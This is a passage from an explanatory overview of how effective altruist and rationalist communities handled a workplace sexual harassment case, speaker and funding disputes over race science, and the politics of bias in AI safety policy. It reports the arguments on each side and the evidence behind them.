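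Lorenz learned of the document only because one of the recipients told her privately and begged her not to let HR know. She contacted the Community Health team, which arranged for her and the colleague to work in separate rooms, until CEA told it to leave the matter to HR. About nine months after the colleague sent the document, nobody had opened an investigation, and Lorenz made a formal complaint in August 2025.

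CEA asked outside lawyers to judge the case, but its own legal team carried out the interviews and didn't let Lorenz see the document. In October 2025 the lawyers concluded that it was harassment. CEA ordered the two employees to have no contact, although they worked in the same office and could still attend the same events. Staff suggested giving them separate walking routes and mealtimes. CEA also promised training for managers and new policies. Lorenz found this intolerable, resigned and appealed to the board.

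A second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act 2010. The Act covers conduct whose "purpose or effect" is to violate someone's dignity or create a hostile or humiliating environment for them. An employer therefore can't dismiss a complaint just because the harasser meant no harm. The investigator must also consider the circumstances and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect, so feeling offended isn't enough to prove harassment.

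The investigator also found that CEA had failed to take the reasonable steps to prevent harassment that the Worker Protection Act 2023 requires. CEA had told him that its employees are unusually open with their managers. He didn't accept this as an excuse, because each manager should have seen that the material was too personal to pass around. According to Lorenz, the investigator found no sign that any manager had recognised sexual harassment and deliberately ignored it.

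CEA then quickly changed its response. It began a process that led to the colleague's resignation, hired an experienced HR manager and adopted a policy on professional and personal interactions. The chief executive sent Lorenz a written apology, which she thought was sincere. In the settlement, she gave up her legal claims in return for compensation. CEA paid for her lawyer and agreed to leave out a confidentiality clause, so she was free to publish.

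The chief executive also apologised publicly under her post. He explained that the colleague had come to HR with complaints about somebody's behaviour, which CEA had a duty to treat confidentially and without retaliation. He said staff had focused on those complaints and failed to act on the harmful material that came with them. Lorenz replied that a document with so many readers was no longer a confidential complaint, and that she had been able to complain herself only because one recipient told her about it.

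She still wanted to know why CEA had done so much more after the appeal than before it. She knew that in the meantime she had told the board she meant to write about the case, and that a respected senior man in the community had contacted the chief executive on her behalf. The second investigator's report is another possible reason, since it went further than the first. The chief executive said the law limited what he could disclose, so outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most.

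### Readers who disputed her account

Most readers supported Lorenz, but one commenter, who later deleted some of their comments, argued at length that she had misread an ordinary HR process. They said a good HR department doesn't tell people that a colleague has complained about them, or punish the colleague for complaining. Forum readers hadn't seen the document, and Lorenz had only heard parts of it read aloud and later seen a summary. The commenter thought it was probably a clumsy complaint with too much personal detail. They also thought the legal finding might be more technical than it sounded, and that an organisation that paid for her lawyer and let her publish was "not staffed by monsters".

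Lorenz answered that she had never called anyone a monster or claimed that the leaders knowingly allowed harassment. She thought they had allowed it through negligence and ignorance. She said nobody at CEA had ever raised a problem with her behaviour. She didn't give CEA much credit for the settlement terms, because it had good reason to want her to give up her claims and she wouldn't have signed a confidentiality clause. She invited CEA to correct any factual mistakes.

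Readers had to rely on descriptions of the document, but two sets of outside investigators had judged the case and both found harassment. The chief executive's reply didn't dispute Lorenz's description. The commenter's point about confidentiality is fair, but it doesn't explain why HR left the material about Lorenz in the document. She said that on the first day HR could have told the colleague to stop sharing it, asked him to rewrite his complaint without private information about other people, and dealt separately with what he had written about her.

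Another reader thought HR was right to show the document to the chief operating officer and the legal team, since they would have to judge it. By Lorenz's own account, the colleague did most of the improper sharing. This reduces HR's part in spreading the document, but HR and the senior managers still left it in circulation.

### Why nobody acted

Lorenz thought that CEA's staff had focused too much on the colleague's intentions. She argued that if an organisation assumes its people are honest and well-meaning, and makes intent central to judging misconduct, "you will almost never find abuse". Other readers blamed inexperience, since EA organisations often have young leaders who have worked nowhere else. One gave a simpler explanation. Acting would have meant confronting the colleague and having a painful conversation with Lorenz, but if staff did nothing, she might never find out. These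 explanations are compatible but call for different remedies. An experienced HR manager can make up for other people's inexperience, but may be just as tempted to avoid an awkward conversation.

CEA's policy already required managers to act on suspected harassment, and those who didn't could be disciplined, so a lack of rules wasn't the main problem. Lorenz complained in her appeal that CEA had never investigated the managers who read the document and did nothing. CEA replied that it had wanted to finish quickly for her sake, though nobody had asked her whether she wanted that. The chief executive was one of those managers, so CEA would have had to investigate its own head. That is a strong reason to send complaints involving senior staff to somebody outside the organisation.

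The case also led to an argument about romance at work, because the colleague had twice asked Lorenz out. One reader thought it basic professionalism never to ask out a colleague. Others thought it acceptable if neither person manages the other and a refusal ends the matter. One of them cited an estimate that about 10% of people meet their spouse at work. Another suggested letting an employee ask a colleague out only once, since the colleague then knows of the interest and can bring it up if they change their mind. This rule is easy to follow and enforce, and it doesn't require anyone to judge a person's intentions.

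### Whether harassment is more common in EA

In May 2026 Young (2026), in *EA sexual harassment*, challenged what he saw as a widespread belief that EA is unusually bad. He started from the 19 cases of interpersonal harm that CEA's Community Health team handled in 2021, and judged that three to six of them clearly involved sexual misconduct. Estimates of EA's size at the time ran from 4,700 to 10,000 people, which gives a lowest and highest annual rate of:

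3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

6 ÷ 4,700 ≈ 0.13%

He compared this with a survey of American women at work and with figures from Harvard, Stanford and MIT, which publish how many reports their sex discrimination and harassment offices receive. The table adds the rate for all 19 of CEA's cases.

| What the figure counts | Annual rate |
|---|---|
| CEA: cases that clearly involved sexual misconduct | 0.03% to 0.13% |
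| CEA: all cases of interpersonal harm | 0.19% to 0.40% |
| Universities: formal investigations | 0.09% to 0.17% |
| Universities: all reports | 0.6% to 2% |
| US women at work: survey answers | 1% to 5% |

The last row is much higher partly because surveys also include harassment that nobody reported. It is a rough conversion of a survey finding that 35% of women had experienced sexual harassment at some point in their careers. If the risk is the same every year, that works out to about 4.2% a year over a ten-year career, or about 1.1% a year over a forty-year career.

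CEA's low count doesn't establish how common harassment is in EA. Women made up about 29% of effective altruists in 2022, or roughly 1,400 to 2,900 people on these estimates of EA's size. If they were harassed at the same rate as the women in the survey, there would be about 14 to 145 victims a year. CEA's count of three to six could mean that EA has very little harassment, or that it has a normal amount and CEA hears about a small part of it.

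Many complaints also go to employers and never reach the Community Health team. One commenter suggested multiplying CEA's count by 100 to allow for this, then withdrew the figure when someone pointed out that it implied thousands of incidents among a few thousand people. Young thought multiplying by five might be justified. That alone would raise the rate to between 0.15% and 0.64%, which just reaches the bottom of the range for university reports. Adjusting for EA's smaller share of women would raise it further. Someone objected to that adjustment because EA also has more men for each woman, so a low rate would reflect even better on the men.

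Underreporting affects every community, as another forum member had argued after TIME's report, so it distorts the comparison only if EA members report less or more often than other people. There are reasons to suspect both. A woman who had attended about ten EA conferences wrote that men had made advances to her at more than half of them, by private message, in professional meetings or on walks. This had never happened at the other professional conferences she had attended, about twenty in all. She reported none of the advances, mainly because EA is both a profession and a social scene and she wasn't sure what its rules allowed. She thought things had improved since CEA clarified the rules.

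A woman who works in Washington had the opposite experience. Drunk older men routinely groped people at work events there, she wrote, and women had to put up with it. When something similar happened at an AI policy event with links to EA, the organisers were far more helpful than she would have expected elsewhere. At another event, CEA staff reported a vendor's behaviour to HR before she thought of complaining. If more people in EA feel able to complain, its complaint figures will look worse than those of a place where nobody bothers to report anything. Young described this happening at Durham University, which rose to or near the top of British universities for reported sexual assault after it made reporting easier.

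A survey of individuals avoids some of these problems. In 2018 Scott Alexander asked readers of his blog whether they had ever been sexually harassed. Eighteen percent of the women who identified with EA reported harassment at work, compared with 20% of the other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. The sample included only 99 EA women and 270 others, so the true workplace rate for EA women could have been anywhere from about eleven points lower than the rate for other women to seven points higher. Among Californians, EA women reported more harassment than others, but that group was smaller still and differed in age. Most of the harassment these women described probably happened outside EA.

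None of this evidence can show whether EA is better or worse than similar communities. Stronger evidence may already exist, since CEA's Community Health team did about 40 interviews on gender in 2023 and analysed survey data, but Young couldn't find any published results.

### Whether the comparison matters

Several readers thought Young had misunderstood the comments he quoted. Most of the commenters said that EA had done badly, which doesn't imply that other places do better. One reader believed that EA handles harassment badly and that nearly everyone else does too.

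A woman who had spent years in EA explained why she cared whether it was worse or better than average. If it is worse, women should be more careful there than elsewhere, and people should warn their friends before they apply for jobs. If it is better, as she guessed, such warnings make women more afraid of EA than of more dangerous places, and make men afraid of doing something wrong.

Lorenz guessed that EA is about as bad as comparable communities, but didn't think the comparison very important. Lorenz gave the hypothetical example of a 10% harassment rate at a typical event. An organiser who found a rate of 40% or 0.2% at her own events would need to know why, but one who found 8% should spend her time making her events safer rather than writing a report to show that they were no worse than others. Lorenz also noted that effective altruists don't judge their donations or their treatment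 of animals by what the average person does. Alexander Turner, another forum member, agreed, and wanted people to look for efficient improvements before asking for proof that EA was worse.

One commenter still saw a practical reason to compare EA with other communities. After a scandal, people often say that some cheap and obvious measure would have prevented it. If most organisations lack that measure, or have it and do no better, the problem may be harder than it looks. The comparison is therefore useful to a woman deciding whether to join EA and to anyone choosing between remedies, though CEA could see without it that 11 people shouldn't have had access to that document.

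### The attempt to set minimum standards

In *Discrimination in AI safety* (October 2026), Lorenz and two colleagues asked people to tell them about sexual harassment, workplace harassment and discrimination, especially in AI safety. They had heard many accounts of organisations with weak reporting systems or none. One of the three wrote that she sees sexual harassment and discrimination in the field every week.

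In a confidential call, people can describe what happened to them, or what they saw happen or can prove happened to someone else. They have to give their name to the person they speak to, so that every report has a known source, but they decide how widely the information is shared and can change their minds. The only exception is an imminent threat to somebody's safety, when the three would warn the person in danger.

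Lorenz and her colleagues want to use the reports to write recommendations on complaints policies, conflicts of interest, support for victims, and conduct at events and in shared offices. They plan to ask funders, including Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy, to require minimum standards from the organisations they fund. They also plan to publish an open letter that people in the field can sign. One of the three works for Coefficient Giving, but all are acting independently of their employers and without funding.

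An open call can show whether the same failures occur in different places. It can't measure how common harassment is, because people with bad experiences are much more likely to answer, but that matters less for designing standards. Going to the funders also makes sense, since a condition set by Coefficient Giving would reach a large share of AI safety organisations. Some of these are too small to have an HR department, so they might need money or shared staff to meet the condition. CEA had a written policy when its leaders failed to act, so a funder would also have to ask who hears complaints when the people in charge are involved.

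## Disputes over race science, offensive views and invited speakers

Effective altruists and rationalists find it harder to agree on limits to speech than on rules of conduct, such as a ban on propositioning job applicants. They also struggle to agree on whether a group should invite, host or fund someone whose opinions many of its members find vile. Since 2020 they have quarrelled over a talk in Munich, an animal rights conference, an old email, a Swedish grant and a forecasting festival in Berkeley.

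### The case for open discussion

Anyone who wants to do the most good first has to find out what that is, and the answer may sound absurd or offensive. One forum member gave the example of stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, which they rank among the most cost-effective ways to help animals. They thought nobody would be funding it now if the movement had worried about its image between 2010 and 2021. Worrying that AI could escape human control once sounded just as eccentric.

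*Concerns with ACE's recent behavior* quotes Anna Salamon, a rationalist, who argued that finding the best opportunities can multiply EA's impact by orders of magnitude, and that people find them only if they can trust each other to think honestly and speak openly. She thought money and followers had some value, but less than this honesty and openness. On her view, a movement that keeps quiet about awkward truths to protect its reputation gives up its most valuable asset.

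Judging ideas by the people who hold them also wastes good ideas. If a speaker with nine bad ideas and one good one is excluded, listeners lose the good idea, even though they could have ignored the bad ones. Rationalists recommend "decoupling", which means judging each claim separately from who makes it and what else that person believes.

Many people also fear that exclusion spreads. In the comments on *Some thoughts on the EA Munich Robin Hanson incident*, a CEA employee's personal view of the Munich case, Wei Dai argued that exclusion could spread through a group even if most members opposed it, as long as they were too frightened to object. People keep quiet because anyone who defends an outcast may become the next one, and everyone then overestimates the support for excluding people. Dai added that academics must also have thought each early step towards exclusion was reasonable. Several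 effective altruists had written to Dai privately to say that they shared the worry but couldn't raise it in public.

### The case for limits

Ten effective altruists from under-represented groups made the opposing case anonymously, in advice for people who run EA groups. They asked readers to imagine a member proposing, with evidence and careful reasoning, that men should control women. They argued that most members wouldn't want to debate this seriously, because refuting it would take time they could spend better, and by even considering it they would tell the women present that their equality was open to question.

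They illustrated the harm with an invented case based on several women's real experiences. A man writes in an EA group that women aren't really oppressed. Nobody objects, so a woman with plenty of other work spends hours patiently finding him figures. Two days later he remarks that women need to be controlled for their own good. Other women have stayed out because they are tired of the subject or afraid of seeming irrational, and many men have stayed out to avoid trouble. She can't see these reasons, so she takes their silence for agreement with him. One polite thread can therefore convince a member that the whole group is against her when only one person holds the view.

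In a poll of a Facebook group for women and non-binary effective altruists, 47 of 52 respondents said they had felt put off by a discussion about a minority identity in an EA group. Twenty-seven of the 51 who answered a further question said they had participated less in some area of the community as a result. People who feel alienated may be more likely to join such a group, but the poll also missed everyone who had already left EA. A survey by EA's London group found that women were as likely as men to come to a first event but less likely to come back.

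Groups also don't reopen every question in practice. EA meetings don't begin with a debate on whether EA is a good idea. One animal advocate observed that a Facebook group for the animal movement assumes that animals suffer harm and that people should help them, and anyone who doubts this can argue about it elsewhere. The advocate thought a forum would lose almost nothing by treating the existence of racism the same way. The ten added that limits on discussion can even help a group find the truth, because the people who know most about a form of discrimination are often the first to leave when others discuss it carelessly.

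Their list of topics that members had found alienating shows how awkward it is to decide what to exclude. It includes claims about race and IQ, but also the question of whether severely disabled people's lives are worth living, which Singer has written about, and the idea that people in poor countries matter less because they produce less, which is close to a passage in Beckstead's thesis. Banning everything on it would make it impossible to discuss some of EA's own philosophers. The ten didn't want a ban. They thought some places could be more open than others, and most defenders of open discussion would agree. The two sides still disagree about whether the people who want these debates or the people being debated should have to go elsewhere.

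### What geneticists say about race

The American Society of Human Genetics stated in 2018 that humans cannot be divided into biologically distinct subcategories. It acknowledged that genetic variation correlates with the races people identify with, but called race a social construct. It also said that anyone who tries to use genetics to rank populations fundamentally misunderstands the subject. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies told researchers not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation.

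A professional body can be wrong, and defenders of open inquiry are entitled to say so. But anyone who presents race science as a neglected truth has to explain why specialists reject it, and few people at a local EA meeting or a forecasting festival could check that explanation.

### Robin Hanson in Munich

In July 2020 the EA group in Munich invited Hanson, the economist whose blog gave rise to LessWrong, to speak about reforming tort law, the law on compensation for harm. The organisers expected 25 to 30 people. On 4 August, while advertising the talk, they learned of his writing on rape and on the "redistribution" of sex, which many readers had found disturbing. They asked CEA for advice, and its staff said it could be reasonable either to cancel or to go ahead. Six of the eight volunteers then voted to cancel, one voted against and one was neutral.

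EA Munich (2020) published its reasons, and noted that the organisers disagreed about how strong those reasons were. Because the group often introduces newcomers to EA, it didn't want them to connect Hanson's most notorious remarks with the movement. It also doubted that it could moderate the event well. Some organisers feared that, because Hanson is well known, people would treat his hypothetical arguments as recommendations, and that this could revive contempt for women. But the organisers didn't want to encourage "cancel culture" or allow only uncontroversial ideas. They admitted that they had no method for vetting speakers and had been slow to tell Hanson what was happening. They also linked to a recording of his earlier talk on the same tort law proposal.

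Someone who attended a later debriefing remembered the reasons differently, saying that nearly all the organisers who spoke had wanted to hear Hanson and mainly feared that protesters would disrupt the event, as they had disrupted some of Singer's. If so, the group gave in to a heckler's veto, letting the people most willing to cause trouble decide who may speak. That is a worse reason than the ones in the statement, because it rewards the threat of disruption.

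The CEA employee sympathised with both sides but thought the size of the group mattered. A large university that withdraws an invitation may disappoint thousands of people who wanted to hear the speaker, but a small club has little reason to host someone most of its organisers don't want. The employee also noticed that people who advocate charitable interpretation had been very uncharitable to eight volunteers. If the volunteers had read more of Hanson's work before writing to him, they could have chosen somebody else without embarrassing anyone and avoided most of the trouble.

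### Animal Charity Evaluators and the CARE conference

Animal Charity Evaluators (ACE) recommends charities to donors and makes grants, so its opinion of a charity can affect that charity's funding. In August 2020 it withdrew its speakers from the Conference on Animal Rights in Europe (CARE), which belongs to the charity Anima International. Another speaker, who ran an Anima branch, had questioned on Facebook whether the animal movement should spend resources on anti-racism. He had also "liked" a comment calling an organisation that promotes racial diversity in the movement a hate group. Two of ACE's three speakers were women of colour. ACE said that asking staff to take part alongside him would break its anti-discrimination policy.

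According to Anima, he had planned to talk about campaigning tactics, using Black Lives Matter as the example, and had already agreed to change his topic. He eventually withdrew. Anima also said it first heard of ACE's concerns when ACE emailed to freeze Anima's share of an ACE fund for about four months, on the grounds that Anima's staff had behaved in a racist way. Anima added that the sum was not substantial and that it could see reasons for the freeze. ACE replied that this account didn't match its understanding of events, but declined to give its own version.

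ACE released the money around December. But in its 2020 review, it downgraded Anima from "top" charity to "standout". It rated Anima's leadership and culture as weak, although staff reported above-average satisfaction and overwhelmingly described the culture as inclusive. A year earlier, under somewhat different criteria, ACE had rated both leadership and culture as strong. In the new review, it said that Anima's leaders may have held back racial equity in the movement by publicly debating its relevance.

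The dispute became public in 2021 through *Concerns with ACE's recent behavior*, whose author stayed anonymous for fear of losing job opportunities in the animal movement. The author argued that charities would now censor their staff to please ACE, and noted that ACE had announced it couldn't fund projects that didn't support its views on diversity, equity and inclusion. An ACE board member disputed that ACE had tried to cancel the speaker, and Anima confirmed that ACE had never formally asked the organisers to drop him.

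ACE was entitled to keep its staff away from the conference. Lowering a charity's rating because of its leaders' arguments is harder to defend. The leaders had asked whether donations meant for animals should pay for work on racism, which is the kind of question effective altruists are supposed to ask. ACE could answer that leaders who alienate colleagues make their charity less effective, which is something an evaluator should consider. ACE had also seen private messages that it wouldn't publish, even though Anima asked it to, so donors can't judge how much they affected the rating. ACE has since said that people across the political spectrum care about animals and that it wants to welcome their support.

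One reader agreed with the criticism but feared that yet another post against cancel culture would make members who sympathise with social justice feel that the forum was not for them. The forum had lately carried many more posts against cancel culture than in favour of diversity work, and readers had scored them higher. Someone else replied that people should prioritise saying true and important things, and that constant demands for tact also do harm. This person said that most of the effective altruists they knew, especially those with some authority, already felt unable to explain their thinking on certain subjects.

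### Bostrom's email and the Swedish grant

In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material. In it he used a racial slur and endorsed an insulting claim about Black people's intelligence. He apologised, called the slur repulsive and said the email had never reflected his views. But he did not say whether he thought genes contribute to differences between groups. He said only that it wasn't his field and that he would leave the question to others, which many readers thought spoiled the apology.

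CEA condemned Bostrom's words within days and said that EA rests on the belief that all people count equally. Oxford University, where he worked, investigated. Bostrom later said the university told him in August 2023 that it didn't consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. His Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, but its disputes with the university began before the scandal. The philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring in 2020.

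The Swedish magazine Expo reported at around the same time that the Future of Life Institute had offered $100,000 to a foundation connected to *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right news site. The institute said it had dropped the grant after looking more closely at the foundation, and no money changed hands. Arguments for open discussion don't justify the offer, because a funder can read a far-right newspaper, and even debate its editor, without giving it money. The remaining question is how the offer got past the institute's first checks.

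JSc (2024), in *EA should unequivocally condemn race science*, treated both episodes as part of a pattern. JSc had worked at EA organisations and was now ashamed to admit it at parties. JSc complained that members always looked for the kindest interpretation of racist remarks, and that this harmed the members whose equality those remarks denied. JSc also accused the community of refusing to distance itself from Bostrom. CEA's statement is evidence against this for organisations, though individual members did defend him.

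An organisation can condemn an idea without forbidding people to discuss it. CEA condemned Bostrom's email while hundreds of people argued about it on the forum CEA runs. Much of what JSc wanted is therefore compatible with open discussion, unless the condemnation makes members afraid to disagree, which it might in a movement where a few organisations control most of the jobs.

### The Manifest festival

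Manifest is a festival about prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the odds serve as forecasts. The company Manifold and a related charity, Manifund, ran it in June 2024 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley. Lighthaven belongs to Lightcone Infrastructure, which also runs LessWrong. *The Guardian* then reported that the speakers included people with racist or eugenic views.

An attendee made a similar complaint in *My experience at the controversial Manifest 2024* (2024), although they thought the newspaper's article was flawed. They counted eight special guests with links to eugenics or race science at Manifest and LessOnline, a rationalist gathering held shortly before it. They said these guests had attracted others who came mainly for those subjects and used euphemisms to test how receptive strangers were. The attendee had otherwise enjoyed the events, found people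 extremely friendly and would probably go again. They used a pseudonym because they didn't know how rationalists would treat them.

Austin Chen, who had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, defended the choices in *Why so many “racists” at Manifest?* (2024). Most of the programme had nothing to do with race. Chen had looked for notable people who had something interesting to say and whom attendees would enjoy hearing. The most disputed guest was the writer Richard Hanania, who had once written under a pseudonym against interracial marriage and has since described moving away from extremism. Chen found some of Hanania's posts distasteful but valued his public support for prediction markets. Chen also argued that prediction markets need people who disagree, because a bet requires somebody to take the other side.

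Chen also accepted part of the criticism. Months before the festival, the organisers had worried that they had invited too many controversial people, and tried to balance them with guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". They feared what rationalists call evaporative cooling. Suppose 10 of 100 attendees are keen on race science. If their presence puts off 20 of the other 90 and attracts 5 more enthusiasts, the next festival has 15 enthusiasts among 85 people. Their share has risen from 10% to about 18%, although the organisers never wanted more of them.

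The replies to Chen include some of the best evidence on the effects of such invitations. A Black attendee had almost stayed away because of Hanania, and at the festival overheard someone ask him why minorities do badly in so many fields. This person had pleasant conversations with several of the "edgy" guests and felt fine afterwards, but thought many reasonable people wouldn't, and asked others not to dismiss that reaction as a lack of curiosity. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, the sort of person Manifest wants, wrote that they don't attend because of such guests, since they wanted to talk about forecasting rather than "balance out" somebody else's views on race.

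Another reader argued that these views differ from ordinary controversies because people can argue fiercely about nuclear power without making anyone unwelcome, whereas racist beliefs are about some of the people present and challenge their right to be there. A critic replied that every belief puts somebody off. An anti-nuclear campaigner might refuse to attend a conference with a pro-nuclear speaker, but in the critic's view, asking organisers to remove the speaker would still be a heckler's veto.

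Participants tested the point on an imaginary speaker, Alice, who believes that everyone called Bob is a dangerous alien whom she should attack. The critic agreed that organisers could turn her away, but only because she might commit a crime. Someone then suggested an Alice who believes only that Bobs don't matter morally, and who promises to treat them politely. Another participant objected that racism is frightening because governments have acted on such beliefs for centuries and might do so again, which the example leaves out. A campaigner against nuclear power has nothing comparable to fear from its supporters. This distinguishes the two cases, but organisers would still have to decide which other beliefs justify turning a speaker away.

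Chen said that 15% to 25% of attendees probably identified with EA and that no EA funder had sponsored the festival. Manifest was held again in 2025 and later announced speakers for another edition.

### What funders did

Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, announced in June 2024 that it would stop funding several small areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. In the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz said that some grants took his attention, energy and political influence as well as money. He objected to readers who reduced this to public relations, and said he was tired of seeing someone he loathed on a platform, "only to discover I paid for the platform".

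Moskovitz thought that rationalists' habit of decoupling had become a kind of purity test, which admitted people with the most extreme opinions as long as they held one true and unpopular view. He wrote that he couldn't choose the community's norms, but "I can control whether I fuel it". Oliver Habryka, who heads Lightcone, called the policy a blacklist. He wanted funders to judge Lightcone by its effect on the danger from AI, and argued that anyone who provides a place for discussion nearly always ends up hosting people they find despicable.

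Manifest probably didn't cause Lightcone's loss of funding, since the dates don't quite fit. Good Ventures made its announcement on 14 June, before the argument about the festival reached the EA Forum, and the withdrawal had begun earlier. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* records $2.59 million for LessWrong and new projects, and a $370,000 "exit grant" for Lightcone's other work. Disputes over speakers may still have played a part, because Hanania's invitation to the previous year's Manifest had already caused a backlash.

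The new policy affected far more than the speakers people had complained about. In an appeal to donors, quoted by Pollock in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Lightcone said that Good Ventures would stop funding almost all projects involved in "rationality community building", even if that was a fraction of their work. In a May 2025 podcast, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that a project now had to pose an obviously low risk to Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided, and Open Philanthropy sent them a written reply.

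Good Ventures has since loosened some of the restrictions. In October 2025 it said it would again consider research on whether digital minds matter morally, along with a wider range of right-of-centre work on AI policy. It didn't mention the rationalist community in the announcement.

### Whether exclusion spread and who stayed away

Dai's prediction has mostly not come true for individual speakers. Hanson was on Manifest's list four years after Munich, Hanania was invited back after the complaints of 2023, and Oxford didn't dismiss Bostrom. In 2020 the CEA employee had seen a few worrying incidents over several years, but no pattern. Another participant in that discussion estimated a 2% to 5% chance that defending free speech would ever lose them an important opportunity. The forum has hardly become hostile to such defences, since Chen's post scored 189 and JSc's scored 7, though JSc wrote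 after most people had tired of the subject.

Dai's fear looks most justified when it comes to funding. Moskovitz said he had first tried to deal with troublesome grants one by one, but couldn't predict from an application which would embarrass him, so he began excluding broad categories. Projects that had never invited anyone offensive lost access to his money because of the community they belonged to. He told Habryka that he hadn't intended to frighten people and would try to reduce the effect.

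People on both sides have also been afraid to speak openly. The critic of ACE, the critic of Manifest and the ten people who wrote about alienating discussions all withheld their names. The CEA employee had received private messages from opponents of cancel culture and from people worried about hostility to social justice, and most of them thought the other side dominated online. Each group may be right about the places where its members need jobs or friends. ACE's critic feared an evaluator with strong views on racial equity, and Manifest's critic feared the organisers of rationalist events.

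Some people stayed away, as the forecaster did, but nobody has counted them. White and non-White members reported similar satisfaction in the EA Survey, but the survey can't measure how many people stayed away, because someone who read about Manifest and decided never to attend an EA event wouldn't have filled it in.

### Discussing, inviting, hosting and funding

Much of the conflict comes from treating four different decisions as one. One is whether a forum should permit a discussion. Permitting it endorses very little, and readers can skip the discussion or reply. The burden falls on members who feel obliged to answer the same argument every month. Moderators can ease that burden by keeping the argument to one thread or closing the thread once people start repeating themselves.

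Organisers choose speakers from thousands of possible people, so leaving someone out is not an injustice. They can reasonably ask what a guest will add to the event and who will stay away because of that guest. Hanania's work on prediction markets was relevant to Manifest, but relevance is a weaker defence of inviting several guests like him, because each one adds less that is new and together they change who attends. Withdrawing an invitation humiliates the speaker in public and draws more attention to their offensive views.

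A venue has less reason to vet opinions. Lightcone rented Lighthaven to a customer and let them choose the speakers. If it began to judge every guest, each faction would give it a list of people to exclude. Another critic has already attacked Lightcone for hosting people who are building the AI systems its own community fears. A venue can still insist on rules of conduct, and Manifest's organisers had hired guards, appointed two people to hear complaints and barred some people for past behaviour.

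Donors have the strongest claim to follow their own conscience, since nobody is entitled to their money. Giving through an intermediary doesn't protect them from blame. Moskovitz recalled that people in San Francisco still held him responsible for a controversial district attorney he hadn't voted for, because he had once funded unrelated work by a group that later backed the man. But Good Ventures supplies so much of the money in AI safety that what Moskovitz is personally unwilling to fund can decide which organisations survive. Several people in the discussion, including Moskovitz and Habryka, wanted more large donors for this reason. With five funders of similar size, any one of them could refuse to fund a platform without forcing it to close.

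## What speaking about race and gender does to political support for AI safety

Only governments can force AI companies to follow rules, so AI safety groups that want such rules need political support as well as donations. These groups disagree about whether speaking openly about racism and sexism would bring them allies or drive allies away.

### Two ways to win support

A lasting American law on AI will probably need votes from both parties, so some people in AI safety want to avoid any cause that sounds left-wing. A Republican senator who would support tests for dangerous AI may refuse to join a coalition that also campaigns for racial justice. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of opinion in Germany and the United States, similarly hypothesizes that Republicans will oppose controls on AI output meant to reduce bias, but will more readily accept controls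 meant to improve safety, which fits conservative concerns about security.

The commentator Anton Leicht opposes building a popular movement of any kind. In Transformer's spring 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he argues that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run campaign could ruin both. He also fears an "omnicause" in which extinction drops out of the final bill because other issues draw bigger crowds. The same worry applies to race and gender, though he isn't talking about them in particular.

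Alex McCoy, who builds alliances on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape the result. The AI industry has far more money than its critics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund whose backers include AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy thinks safety groups can compete only by allying with people who have power of their own, such as workers and voters. He also follows an old organisers' rule, "center the most impacted", because those people will fight hardest. With AI, those people include poorly paid content moderators in Nairobi and women whom strangers have humiliated with fake sexual images.

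Few such people take part today. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI risk, doubts that a group like this can find solutions that benefit everyone, and asks, "how do you know how I feel?" On this view, not speaking about race and gender is also a political choice, because it leaves the movement with the supporters it already has.

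Transformer acknowledges that nobody has figures showing that a more diverse movement would find it easier to pass laws. The two sides are closer on race and gender than they first appear. McCoy expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and a group could campaign on all four without mentioning racism or sexism.

### Britain's institute drops bias

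On 14 February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted the institute's work wouldn't change. In a statement on the UK Parliament website, he said its staff had never centred their work on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, disagreed. He told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the government had previously promised to tackle a wider range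 of harms through its own institute, and that it was unclear whether the government still had a plan to do so.

Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. His department was dealing with bias through other projects, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination. He also kept the central concern of AI safety, writing that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

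This is good evidence that a government can drop bias from an AI institute's remit and keep working on loss of control. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. But Britain's decision doesn't show that bias had been a political burden. Kyle belonged to a Labour government, and he justified the change by citing national security, crime and what the public expected of the institute. The institute kept its support, but for people who count discrimination as a safety problem, it also gave up part of its job. Nobody knows whether it would have lost support if it had kept bias in its remit.

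### The order against "woke AI"

In July 2025 the United States went further, with an executive order that treated some work on bias as a fault in itself. When he signed it, Trump said that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025).

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and are neutral tools that don't slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). One of the order's examples is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the American founders and Vikings when users asked for pictures of them.

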